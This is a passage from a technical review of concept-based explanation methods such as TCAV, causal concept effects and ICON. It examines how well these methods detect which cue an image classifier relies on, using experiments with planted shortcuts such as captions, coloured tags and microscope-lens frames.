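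They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise, in six tasks that covered the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. Each task showed four pictures with their maps. The person then rated, on 10-point scales, how important the image and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

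People using the maps identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 judgements (50 people, six tasks each), chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either rated the two cues about equally or rated the wrong one higher. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right cue, the other did not, so an analyst with both maps would still have needed to know which one to trust.

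However, the scoring depends on the removal test. People who saw the noise-free network's maps for cabs judged the caption more important, and Kim and colleagues counted this as an error because the network could classify cabs without captions. But that judgment was reasonable if the network would have followed a false caption. The results for the 100% network are stronger evidence against the maps. Its captions were uninformative in training, yet people who saw its maps for cabs found no clear difference in importance between the two cues.

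Mucsányi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same saliency maps. They take the noise level as the ground truth and expect the noise-free network to rely on the caption because it is such an easy cue. SmoothGrad highlights the word "cab" most prominently for this network, so they count the result in SmoothGrad's favour.

But the noise level doesn't determine which of two perfect cues a network learns. Elsewhere in the textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues themselves warn against judging an explanation by what people expect a model to use. They also note that rescaling the other maps might make the caption stand out just as strongly. Testing the network on a picture of a cab captioned "zebra" would have distinguished the two readings better, but neither the paper nor the textbook reports such a test.

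The participants also did not judge any TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues read the TCAV plots themselves and compared that reading with the participants' readings of saliency maps, so the 52% does not show how well the participants would have done with TCAV.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a 2022 book chapter that Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, wrote with two others, states that people almost always identified the right cue when they had TCAV scores. The original paper describes no group that was given these scores. The chapter also reports 52% of judgements as 52% of users, which would mean that 26 people were right and 24 were wrong.

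The chapter also makes the networks more clear-cut than they were in the original paper. In the chapter, each network uses only the caption or only the object, and of the two networks in the human study, one depends on the caption and the other on the object. In the original, both of those networks relied more on the image when classifying cabs. The chapter adds a removal test in which only the text remains, which would have filled a real gap. It may draw on unpublished work, but it gives no results for this test and no numbers for the TCAV group, so the original paper is the better guide to what the experiment found.

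### Coloured tags

De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a conflict test to evaluate their own method, Visual-TCAV, against TCAV. They used the same three classes but replaced the captions with tags. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position: a purple "Z" for zebras, a magenta "T" for taxis and a cyan "C" for cucumbers. They trained five small convolutional networks on data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures had a tag.

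The conflict test used 200 new pictures of each class with the wrong tags. Taxis got the "Z", cucumbers the "T" and zebras the "C". High accuracy on these pictures meant that a network relied more on the object than on the tag, and low accuracy meant the reverse.

As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell for all three classes. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis. De Santis and colleagues found that even networks trained with a small share of tagged pictures relied too heavily on the "T". This is surprising because the tags were far less useful in training than the objects. With tags on 25% of the pictures, a classifier that used only tags would score 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 50%, while one that used only the objects could score 100%. But the training tags were never wrong, so giving them a large weight did not add to the network's training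 errors.

The same network also had to classify the 75% of training pictures that had no tag, so it would presumably have done well on new, untagged pictures of cucumbers. By Kim and colleagues' criterion, it would then have counted as relying on the image. The conflict test shows how incomplete that description would have been.

Accuracy held up better on taxis, staying high for every network except the one trained with 100% tags, so the other networks could evidently recognise a taxi. But the test paired taxis only with the "Z", which the networks mostly ignored. They might have classified a taxi with a "C" as a cucumber, so the high accuracy does not show that the taxi generally influenced their predictions more than the tag did.

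The network trained on fully tagged data had learned an economical rule. It classified any picture without a "T" or a "C" as a zebra, whether or not there was a "Z". With three classes, two tags are enough, because the absence of both identifies the third. If the network applied this rule perfectly, its answers would be:

| Object | Correct tag | No tag | Wrong tag in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
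| zebra | zebra | zebra | cucumber |
| taxi | taxi | zebra | zebra |
| cucumber | cucumber | zebra | taxi |

A removal test would give 100% accuracy for zebras and 0% for the other two classes. Someone who read these results class by class would conclude that the network recognised zebras from the image, even though it used no cue for zebras.

The same explanation could account for the cab result from 2018. A network trained on noise-free captions could learn the words "zebra" and "cucumber" and answer "cab" whenever both were missing. It would classify every uncaptioned cab correctly and every uncaptioned cucumber incorrectly. Caption noise would make this rule fail, because words such as "rabbit" would appear on all three classes, and the network would have to learn what cucumbers look like. Accuracy without captions would then be high for cabs at every noise level and would rise with noise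 for cucumbers, as Kim and colleagues reported.

If this account is right, the high image score for cabs in the noise-free network was a false positive that the researchers counted as a success. There is no direct evidence that their network worked this way. One could check by counting how often it answered "cab" for uncaptioned zebras and cucumbers, which the accuracy on cabs does not measure.

### TCAV scores for the tags

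TCAV gave sensible results for the network trained without tags. The objects had high scores, and the tags' scores indicated no effect or a negative one. For the other four networks, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, even as accuracy on the wrongly tagged pictures fell.

For a network trained on partly tagged data, two high scores may both be correct, since the taxi and the "T" can each raise the taxi logit. But the scores don't show which raises it more. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV, which counts the signs of the directional derivatives and ignores their sizes. The problem is more serious with the fully tagged data, because that network barely recognised the objects, so a high score for an object is a false positive.

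The choice of examples may have contributed. To compute the CAV for a tag, De Santis and colleagues contrasted random pictures that carried the tag with pictures of the three classes that carried the other two tags. Suppose that, in the fully tagged network, the "T" and the "C" each lower the zebra logit by 10 and nothing else affects it. If half of the comparison pictures carry each of these tags, the formula for a difference-of-means CAV gives the "Z" a concept sensitivity of

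0 + (0 − ½) × (−10) + (0 − ½) × (−10) = 10

The "Z" gets a TCAV score of 1, although adding it to a picture does not change the logit. The CAV points towards the "Z" but also away from the other two tags, and moving away from those tags raises the logit.

The concept "zebra" could get a high score in the same way. Its examples were pictures of zebras, and the comparison pictures were taxis and cucumbers with random tags. If the zebras had no tags and each tag appeared on a third of the comparison pictures, the sensitivity would be 6.7 and the score would again be 1. These calculations assume that the TCAV scores came from the same examples as the Visual-TCAV scores and that the rest of the network is linear. They show that the zebra and its tag could both look important because the network used absence as a cue, even if the network relied on neither of them.

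Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of nearly zero in this network. It discards the negative weights in a CAV, through which the "T" and the "C" enter the calculation above. But because it keeps only positive evidence, it could not show that the network classified a picture as a zebra because the tags were missing. Comparing the network's answers to pictures with and without tags showed this.

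For the other concepts, the Visual-TCAV attributions largely agreed with the conflict test. For example, the attribution of "zebra" fell as accuracy on zebras fell, while that of the "C" rose. This is encouraging, but De Santis and colleagues designed the method, the tags and the test, and trained only one network on each version of the data. They computed the attributions at the last convolutional layer. If they computed the TCAV scores there too, and only averaging and a linear layer followed, the score for each CAV could only be 0 or 1. Comparing Visual-TCAV with the average size of the concept sensitivities would show how much of its advantage comes from not counting signs. The finding that TCAV could not rank the cues is easier to trust, since it also follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on Visual-TCAV being right.

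De Santis and colleagues also updated the saliency study, using OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of human raters. They generated explanations of 60 pictures for the untagged and the fully tagged network, and asked GPT-5 which cue appeared more important. It was right for 98% of the Visual-TCAV explanations, 66% of those from integrated gradients and 72% of those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser saliency map from a layer's feature maps. "Don't know" counted as wrong. GPT-5 gave that answer for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps and was right for about 84% of the rest.

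The Visual-TCAV explanations included a number and example pictures for each concept, whereas the saliency methods provided a single map. GPT-5 could therefore answer by picking the larger number. The study also left out zebras, the class for which the fully tagged network relied on neither the object nor its tag. The study shows that Visual-TCAV's output is easy to read in clear cases, but provides weaker evidence about whether the method gets difficult cases right.

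### Cats and dogs with captions

The sign of the concept sensitivity can also mislead. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, printed white captions at random angles and sizes on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one AlexNet on pictures whose captions always named the animal and another on pictures captioned with random words. Like Kim and colleagues, they made the concept examples by printing captions over shuffled pixels.

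They then computed how the output for "dog" responded to the concept "caption reads 'cat'" in the fifth layer of the first network. Their test pictures included cats and dogs with both captions, so half of the captions were wrong. The concept sensitivity was positive for every picture, giving a TCAV score of 1. This suggests that the word "cat" makes the network more likely to answer "dog", even though no dog in the training data had that caption.

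A network could have learned to ignore the captions, so the training data alone does not prove the score wrong. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's own method provides better evidence. They copy the part of the network after the chosen layer, retrain the copy to detect the concept, then run both versions on the same pictures and look for combinations of outputs that rarely occur. In their method, a score of 1 means a relationship has no counterexamples, and 0.5 means there is no measurable relationship.

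The rule that a picture classified as a dog does not have a "cat" caption scored 0.96. The test pictures included dogs captioned "cat", so this result works somewhat like a conflict test and suggests that the network followed the word. This inference holds only if the retrained copy detected the caption and not the animal, which is plausible because it learned from shuffled pictures.

The sensitivities may be positive because the two captions look alike. If the comparison examples had no captions, the CAV would point partly towards white text in general, which appeared in every training picture of a dog. Or the "cat" caption may have raised both logits. If the word "cat" adds 1 to the dog logit and 5 to the cat logit, it gets a TCAV score of 1 for both classes while pushing the network's answer towards "cat". Contrasting "cat" captions with "dog" captions would address the first problem,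 and measuring the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits would address the second.

A more flexible concept classifier did not help. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili got similar results when they replaced the linear classifier with their retrained copy but still used gradients.

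## Experiments that change one cue and hold the rest fixed

The caption experiments compared concept scores with accuracy, which changes only when a network changes its answer. A finer comparison is to change a single cue in each picture and measure how much the output shifts.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give this measurement a formal definition. The causal concept effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* is

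CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *I* is an image, *f*(*I*) is the probability that the network assigns to a class, and E is an average over images. The notation do(*C* = 1) means making the concept present in an image, whether or not it was already there, and changing nothing else. To compute the effect exactly, one makes a counterfactual pair from every image and averages the differences in output.

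Without the interventions, the formula becomes a contrast between observed images, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp:

ConExp = E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 1] − E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 0]

ConExp compares the network's average output on images that happen to show the concept with its average output on images that don't. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, and a network recognises bicycles without using cars. On average, it will give a higher bicycle probability to photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. ConExp is therefore positive, but editing out the cars would not change the output, so the causal effect is zero.

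Goyal and colleagues measured both quantities in small fully connected networks trained to classify pictures of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. They varied how closely colour matched orientation across the training datasets, and made exact counterfactual pairs by recolouring the bars.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | ConExp | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
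| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The make-up of the data almost determines ConExp. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars in the first dataset are horizontal. A network that classifies every bar correctly therefore has a ConExp of 0.20, whichever cue it uses. The same calculation gives 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 for the other rows, close to the measured values.

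TCAV measures how consistent the sign of an effect is, so a score of 1.00 beside a true effect of 0.58 is not necessarily an error. The scores also put the networks in nearly the right order. But the networks relied more on colour when the correlation in the data was stronger, so a score that measured only that correlation would have ordered them equally well, as ConExp did.

The first row is a clearer test because that network ignored colour, yet TCAV still gave colour a score of 0.76. In another dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network again learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. If the CAV examples came from the same biased data, the colour CAV would also have captured orientation, which would be enough to produce the false positive.

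The results on photographs were similar. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object onto pictures of bathrooms and showers and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two rooms apart. When the object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its true effect was 0.13 and its TCAV score was 0.72. They chose these rooms because networks easily confuse them. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the object, so a correlation in the data was not enough to make a network rely on the object.

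Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates an image from a concept label, a class label and a list of random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives an approximate counterfactual pair. On the four bar datasets, this method estimated effects of 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, all within 0.05 of the true values. A second version, which regenerated real images with the other colour, estimated 0.00, 0.04, 0.26 and 0.30. The true effect on the second dataset, where it estimated 0.04, was 0.39.

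Without the exact pairs, it would have been hard to know which version to trust. The paper suggests checking that the class itself has a large effect and that a random dummy concept has almost none, but notes that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

### Coloured bars without a correlation

Schrouff and colleagues used the same kind of picture but made colour independent of orientation. (Been Kim co-wrote both studies.) Their three-layer network classified every test bar's orientation correctly. They then computed one CAV from red to green and another from horizontal to vertical.

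Colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers. It appeared to favour the class in the first two layers and to count against it in the third. Concept sensitivities were smaller for colour than for orientation, but the TCAV score does not depend on their size.

Perfect accuracy shows that colour did not change the network's answers, although it may have moved the logits slightly. If so, TCAV may have found the correct sign of a negligible effect. A small tilt of the colour CAV towards orientation would also produce a consistent sign. When Schrouff and colleagues resampled the examples, the scores of irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5. Goyal and colleagues reported a TCAV score of zero for colour on balanced bars and concluded that colour was irrelevant. The resampling result casts doubt on that conclusion, because a different set of examples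 might have given a score of 1.

The integrated score, which multiplies the average sensitivity by the distance from a baseline, worked much better. Colour contributed close to 0, while orientation contributed about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones. Each concept's integrated score was also consistently higher in a network trained to recognise it than in one for which it was irrelevant, both for bars and for objects pasted onto scenes.

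This does not make the size of the score a reliable measure of reliance. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which the network is undecided, Schrouff and colleagues derive

contribution = cos²*θ* × (*p* − 0.5)

where *p* is the probability of the class and *θ* is the angle between the CAV and the direction that determines the output. A perfectly aligned CAV can score up to 0.5, but one that is 60 degrees off can score only a quarter of that. With few examples and many activations, chance differences between the examples tilt the CAV, so even the cue that decides the output can get a low score.

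The experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers reduced the examples from 30 per activation to 0.1 per activation, the contrast between relevant and irrelevant networks fell from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers of the larger networks. However, integration cannot correct a CAV that includes another cue, and Schrouff and colleagues list such confounding as one of the method's remaining limitations.

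They also tested whether the scores helped people predict a network's labels. Seventy-eight machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures and guessed whether an ImageNet network would label each one "zebra". Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time, those with concept scores for the whole class 65%, and those who also had scores for each picture 82%.

The scores for a picture may partly reveal the answer. In the formula above, every concept's contribution has the same sign as *p* − 0.5, so a positive score shows that the network favours the class. The formula does not apply exactly to the zebra network, which had a thousand classes. If participants had just read the answers from the scores, they should also have done much better on the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, but their accuracy there was 74%, compared with 68% without explanations,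 not a significant difference. The study therefore supports giving people scores for individual pictures, but it did not test whether they could identify the cue that the network relied on.

### Clothing and tissue slides

Pfau and colleagues built two datasets for testing scores one image at a time. For the first, they replaced the surfaces of the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with patterns. In training, every T-shirt had spirals, other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining clothes had dots or stripes. To measure reliance, they blended a new texture into each test picture, for example making a spiral T-shirt 10% zigzag, and recorded how the prediction changed.

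The second dataset consisted of microscope images of lymph node tissue. The researchers raised the contrast of cancerous tissue and left healthy tissue alone, which made contrast a shortcut. They then changed each test image's contrast by an almost invisible 3% and again used the resulting change in prediction as the ground truth.

They compared the true changes with two sets of scores: those of Robust CAV, which takes a step along the CAV and measures the change in probability, and TCAV's sensitivities for single images. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's rank correlation *τ*, which compares the order of every pair of images. If *P* is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order, and there are no ties,

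*τ* = 2*P* − 1

On the slides, Robust CAV had a *τ* of 0.85. TCAV had one of −0.09, indistinguishable from chance.

This comparison is hard on TCAV. Kim and colleagues designed it to describe whole classes, as Pfau and colleagues acknowledge, and neither dataset tested how well its class scores did. The headline result also comes from an early layer. The researchers report the share of correctly ordered pairs for four layers:

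| Layer, from early to late | Robust CAV | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

A share of 70% corresponds to a *τ* of 0.40. Robust CAV is still clearly better, but TCAV is useful in the later layers.

Pfau and colleagues' tests of other step lengths in the early layer cast doubt on their conclusion that TCAV's gradient is a poor approximation even for small changes. With a step of 0.1, a hundredth of the usual length, Robust CAV still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. The average change in probability was also proportional to step length for steps between 0.1 and 10, so the network responded almost linearly on average. The gradient of the probability along the same CAV should therefore have ordered the pairs nearly as well as the 0.1 step did.

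Part of the gap may come from the choice of output. When a two-class network gives a class the probability *p*, a small change in the difference between the logits changes that probability by about

*p*(1 − *p*) × change in the logit difference

If extra contrast adds 0.1 to the logit difference for every slide, it raises a 50% probability by 2.5 percentage points but a 99% probability by only 0.1 points. A score based on probabilities would also be higher for the first slide, while a score based on logits would be the same for both. Robust CAV's scores and the true changes were both calculated from probabilities, whereas TCAV's original definition uses logits. Pfau and colleagues also describe their TCAV score as a cosine similarity, which would discard the length of the gradient. Testing both methods on the same output would show how much of the gap remains.

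On the clothes, Robust CAV ordered only 64% of the pairs correctly and TCAV 53%, and Robust CAV worked in two neighbouring layers. The researchers suspected that a texture does not shift every picture's activations in the same direction. They measured each pair's shift and calculated how well a single direction could reproduce all the shifts. In the four layers tested, the result was 24% to 44% for textures and 37% to 84% for contrast.

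This only partly supports their explanation. Robust CAV still ordered 89% of the slides correctly in the layer where one direction captured 37% of the contrast shifts, but it failed on clothes in a layer where one direction captured 44%. Still, if adding a concept moves different pictures in different directions, any method that represents the concept by one vector can be right for only some of them.

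### Edited birds and scenes

Image generators can now make such pairs from natural photographs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used Flux2, a recent image generator, to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast. They also made 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes with and without an object such as a car or an umbrella.

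They used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders, networks that split another network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. The features have no names, so the researchers matched each annotated attribute to the feature, or the small group of features, whose activity best fitted the annotations. They then checked whether the matched features responded to the edits:

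score = Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

Each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose an edit changes a bird's plain breast to a spotted one. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of the pairs and off in 5%, their Δ is 0.35. If the "plain" features switch on in 10% and off in 30%, their Δ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55.

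Autoencoders that matched the annotations well did not always respond well to the edits. One type, trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, matched the annotations better as the number of features increased to 2,048, but its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. On the scenes, three of the four types responded less well with very many features. The decline was milder with another image network, DINOv2.

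The four pictures that most strongly activated the feature for "sports ball" were all about tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The feature had evidently picked up the tennis setting instead of the ball. A CAV can have the same flaw, and edited pairs could reveal it, because removing the ball should move the activations back along a correct CAV.

The benchmark tests what the features encode but does not measure how much any classifier relies on them. Testing concept scores would also require running a classifier on both versions of each picture and comparing the change in its output with the score.

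### Colour and shape in the same pixels

A saliency map cannot separate the colour of a digit from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) try to separate them using captions in *Caption-Driven Explainability*. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell fives from eights in data where every five was red and every eight green. They then transplanted parts of the ResNet-50 into CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text.

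The researchers run both networks on the same pictures and correlate their feature maps. Where a map from the digit network resembles one in CLIP, they rescale it to the same size, mean and spread as the CLIP map and replace the CLIP map with it. They then compare how well the pictures match captions about colour and shape before and after the replacement. If the match with colour captions increases most, they conclude that colour is the digit network's dominant concept.

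The method found colour dominant in the network trained on coloured digits, and shape dominant after the network was retrained on grey digits. Both results were expected, but the method still matched some grey digits to colour captions. The transplant also covers at most 3,840 of the digit network's 22,720 feature maps, or 16.9%.

More basically, the transplant leaves out the digit network's last layer, which turns the activations into an answer. Two networks that differ only in that layer would get the same result. Kirichenko and colleagues changed which cue a network relied on by retraining only its last layer. The caption method therefore gives evidence about what the earlier layers encode, but it can miss a difference in which cue networks rely on. For coloured digits, repainting a red five green and recording the answer is a simpler and more direct test.

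### What edited images leave open

Klotz and colleagues found it hard to edit one cue without changing anything else. Of the 2,504 scene pairs that passed an automatic check, human reviewers rejected 36.1%, mostly because part of the object remained. For the bird pairs, reviewers inspected only those that the automatic check had flagged, and the researchers estimate that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

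Even among the final pairs, features matched to attributes not meant to change switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The switching could come from unwanted changes in the pictures or from features that respond to several attributes, and the measurement cannot separate the two.

Unwanted changes are systematic because a generator learns which properties occur together. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes how such correlations lead generators to alter attributes that the user did not ask to change. Strengthening an edit can make this worse, according to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025).

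Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured the problem in chest X-rays, using a generator to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and a classifier to score 14 other findings from 0 to 1. The median finding drifted by 0.46, and those most strongly associated with effusion tended to drift most. Penalising these changes reduced the median drift to 0.20 and hardly affected the intended progression. However, the classifier that measured the drift also guided the editing, so some of the improvement may reflect that classifier's peculiarities. The classifier may also confuse effusion with related findings, in which case some of the measured drift did not occur in the images.

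Unwanted changes bias the measured effect just as an unbalanced audit set biases a CAV. Suppose a linear network ignores effusion but adds 2 to a logit when the heart is fully enlarged, and an edit meant to add only effusion also enlarges the heart by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured effect of effusion is then 0.6. If the same correlation between effusion and heart size has tilted the CAV, the concept score will also be positive, and it will agree with the supposed ground truth even though both are wrong.

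It is sometimes unclear which changes are unwanted. Goyal and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors by replacing each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. A more realistic replacement might have different hair or clothes, and the measured effect would then include the effect of those differences. Both edits are legitimate, but they measure different effects. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect relative to a particular process for generating images. They also assume that one can set a concept without changing the others, but this assumption fails when two concepts exclude each other.

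Even perfect edits, like removal tests, can miss a cue if another one is enough to produce the same output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies this as a general problem with explaining networks by changing one thing at a time. As a result, the causal concept effect depends on the test pictures. If a network outputs "cab" with certainty whenever a picture contains either the vehicle or the word, and never otherwise, the effects of the vehicle and the word are both zero on correctly captioned cabs. For the same network, the effect of the word is 0.4 on a set where only 60% of the pictures show a cab, because adding or removing the word changes the output for the other 40%.

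Averaging can also hide a network's reliance on a cue. If a caption raises the probability of "cab" by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, its average effect is zero. Reporting the spread of the individual effects would reveal this, but it would not help when two cues are each enough on their own to produce the answer. In that case, the tester needs four versions of each picture, with both cues, each cue alone, and neither. Testing every combination of ten cues would require 1,024 versions.

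## Audits of networks with planted shortcuts

Editing a picture tests how a network responds to a cue. One way to test a concept score is to keep the network fixed and vary how strongly a cue correlates with the label in the audit set. If the network ignores the cue, the cue's score should stay near zero however strong the correlation is. Another test plants a shortcut in the training data at several rates and trains one network at each rate. The shortcut's score should rise as the networks rely on it more.

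*ICON decomposition* applies both kinds of test to existing scores and to a new one, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), which scores all concepts together instead of one at a time.

### How ICON divides up a layer

An ICON score is the share of a layer's variance that a concept explains, where variance measures how much the activations differ from picture to picture. The analyst makes two tables with one row per audit picture. Table *H* holds the layer's activations, and table *C* holds the annotated concepts and the correct class labels. After rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the analyst follows five steps:

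1. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts with the largest possible covariance. The concept sum might be 0.8 × "caption" + 0.6 × "cab". This technique, partial least squares, looks for weights *u* and *v*, each of length 1, that maximise Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*).
2. Subtract from each table the part that its own weighted sum accounts for, and look for another pair of sums in what remains. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
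3. For each pair, take the share of the layer's variance that the activation sum accounts for. Multiply it by the share of that sum's variance that the concepts explain in a regression.
4. Divide the product among the concepts. Enter them into the regression one at a time, starting with the largest squared weight in *v*, and credit each concept only with the variance it adds.
5. Add up each concept's credits over all the pairs. The variance that remains is the unexplained share.

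The scores and the unexplained share always total 1, so an analyst can compare layers of different sizes and put yes-or-no concepts on the same scale as numerical ones. A large unexplained share may mean that an important concept is missing from the table or that the layer encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, but ICON cannot distinguish between these causes.

Step 4 is the strongest-first rule that gave the unused caption a share of zero in the cab network. Including the class labels extends the rule to concepts that correlate with a label. Suppose rulers appear in many pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and a network recognises melanoma from the lesion alone. Its activations then correlate with rulers, but more strongly with the melanoma label, so the rule assigns the shared variance to the label.

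None of the five steps uses the weights after the layer being scored. Two networks that differ only in their last layer therefore get identical ICON scores at every earlier layer, even if only one of them relies on a shortcut. The researchers recommend following a concept from layer to layer up to the logits. If its share disappears along the way, the network encoded the concept early but probably didn't use it.

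### A simulation with known answers

The first test used ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of coloured shapes from 16 attributes. The researchers defined 100 concepts and decided how each would influence the pictures and the labels. Two concepts influenced both, so a network could use them as shortcuts. Another 13 influenced only the pictures, and three only the labels. Sixty influenced neither, but each correlated with one of the 15 concepts that influenced the pictures, at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The other 22 were independent of everything. One attribute, which no concept described, carried the signal the network was meant to use.

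They trained 90 networks, covering six mixtures of signal and shortcuts, five layer widths and three random starts. Because they controlled the program, they could calculate how much of a layer's variance came from setting each concept *z*:

true importance = Var(E[*H* | do(*z*)]) / Var(*H*)

After rescaling each method's scores to total 1, they measured its error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the true values. If the true shares are 70% and 30% and a method reports 90% and 10%, the error is 0.2, which is the share of importance that the method put in the wrong place. The median errors, with 500 audit pictures and 30 concepts, were:

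| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fully connected layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second fully connected layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best other method in the first row was the variance each concept explains alone, and in the other two rows it was the variance each concept adds to what the others explain. Both are standard statistical measures that, like ICON, report shares of variance, so the comparison is fair. The comparison with probes and CAVs is less direct, as the researchers acknowledge, because their scores are not shares of variance.

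ICON did better largely because it rejected concepts that were merely correlated with a real influence. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's score for such concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON also needed fewer pictures; its error levelled off at about 250, whereas the added-variance measure needed about 5,000 to reach the same error in the second fully connected layer.

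However, the true values in this test measure what a layer encodes. In the first fully connected layer, the 13 concepts unrelated to the label accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance. At the logit, they accounted for only 1% or 2%. A method that recovered the first layer's values perfectly would therefore assign most of the importance to concepts that hardly affected the output. At the logit, where the shares come closest to measuring reliance, ICON and ordinary regression were nearly tied.

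The simulation also never tested two correlated concepts that both mattered. It sampled the 15 influential concepts independently, and every concept correlated with one of them had a true importance of zero. This setup favors the strongest-first rule.

### A microscope in skin pictures

The second experiment used ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 photographs of skin conditions. The researchers added the round frame of a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma pictures. They trained ten VGG-16 networks, raising that share from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

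The researchers measured reliance by comparing each network's accuracy on test pictures that resembled its training data with its accuracy when no picture had the lens. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 for the 90% network. These figures are averages over nine diagnostic classes, but only the melanoma pictures had changed. A 7-point drop overall therefore means that the share of melanomas the network recognised fell by about 63 percentage points without the lens.

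ICON's score for the lens rose with this difference, from about 0% to 43% of the explained variance at the logits. As expected, both the clean network and the 40% network encoded the lens in their early layers, since it was visible in the pictures, but only the 40% network still encoded it strongly near the output. These percentages exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more of the total in every hidden layer and, at the logits, about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the 40% network.

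Next, the researchers kept the clean network fixed and put the lens in more and more of the audit set's melanoma pictures, raising its correlation with the melanoma label from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. The scores of classifier CAVs and pattern CAVs fluctuated but stayed high.

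They then audited the 40% network for a printed timestamp, which no training picture had contained. This time they varied how often the timestamp appeared with the lens. ICON again gave it less than 1%, pattern CAVs gave it about 9%, and the scores from classifier CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes in the table would have been 5.6%. An analyst using either kind of CAV could therefore have reported the timestamp as one of the more important concepts.

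The CAVs failed partly because TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their size. The researchers converted each TCAV score to its distance from 0.5, so in a layer followed only by linear steps, even a negligible sensitivity gets the maximum score. The average size of the sensitivities would have been a stronger measure to compare against.

The researchers also inferred from the training data that the correct answer was zero, but did not measure it. The clean network could not have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but an unfamiliar black frame might still shift its logits. Researchers could measure this shift by adding the lens to clean pictures and recording the change in the logits.

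### What the strongest-first rule can hide

These tests show that ICON rarely credits an artifact the network never learned. It is a separate question whether ICON finds a weaker cue that the network does use. Suppose a melanoma logit equals 0.6 times the evidence from the lesion plus 0.4 times the presence of the lens, with both cues scaled to a variance of 1. Suppose also that the lesion evidence matches the label exactly, and that the correlation between lens and label is *r*. The label enters the regression first, so

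lens share = 0.4² × (1 − *r*²) / (0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × *r*)

| Correlation in the audit set | Label's share | Lens's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.94 | 98% | 2% |

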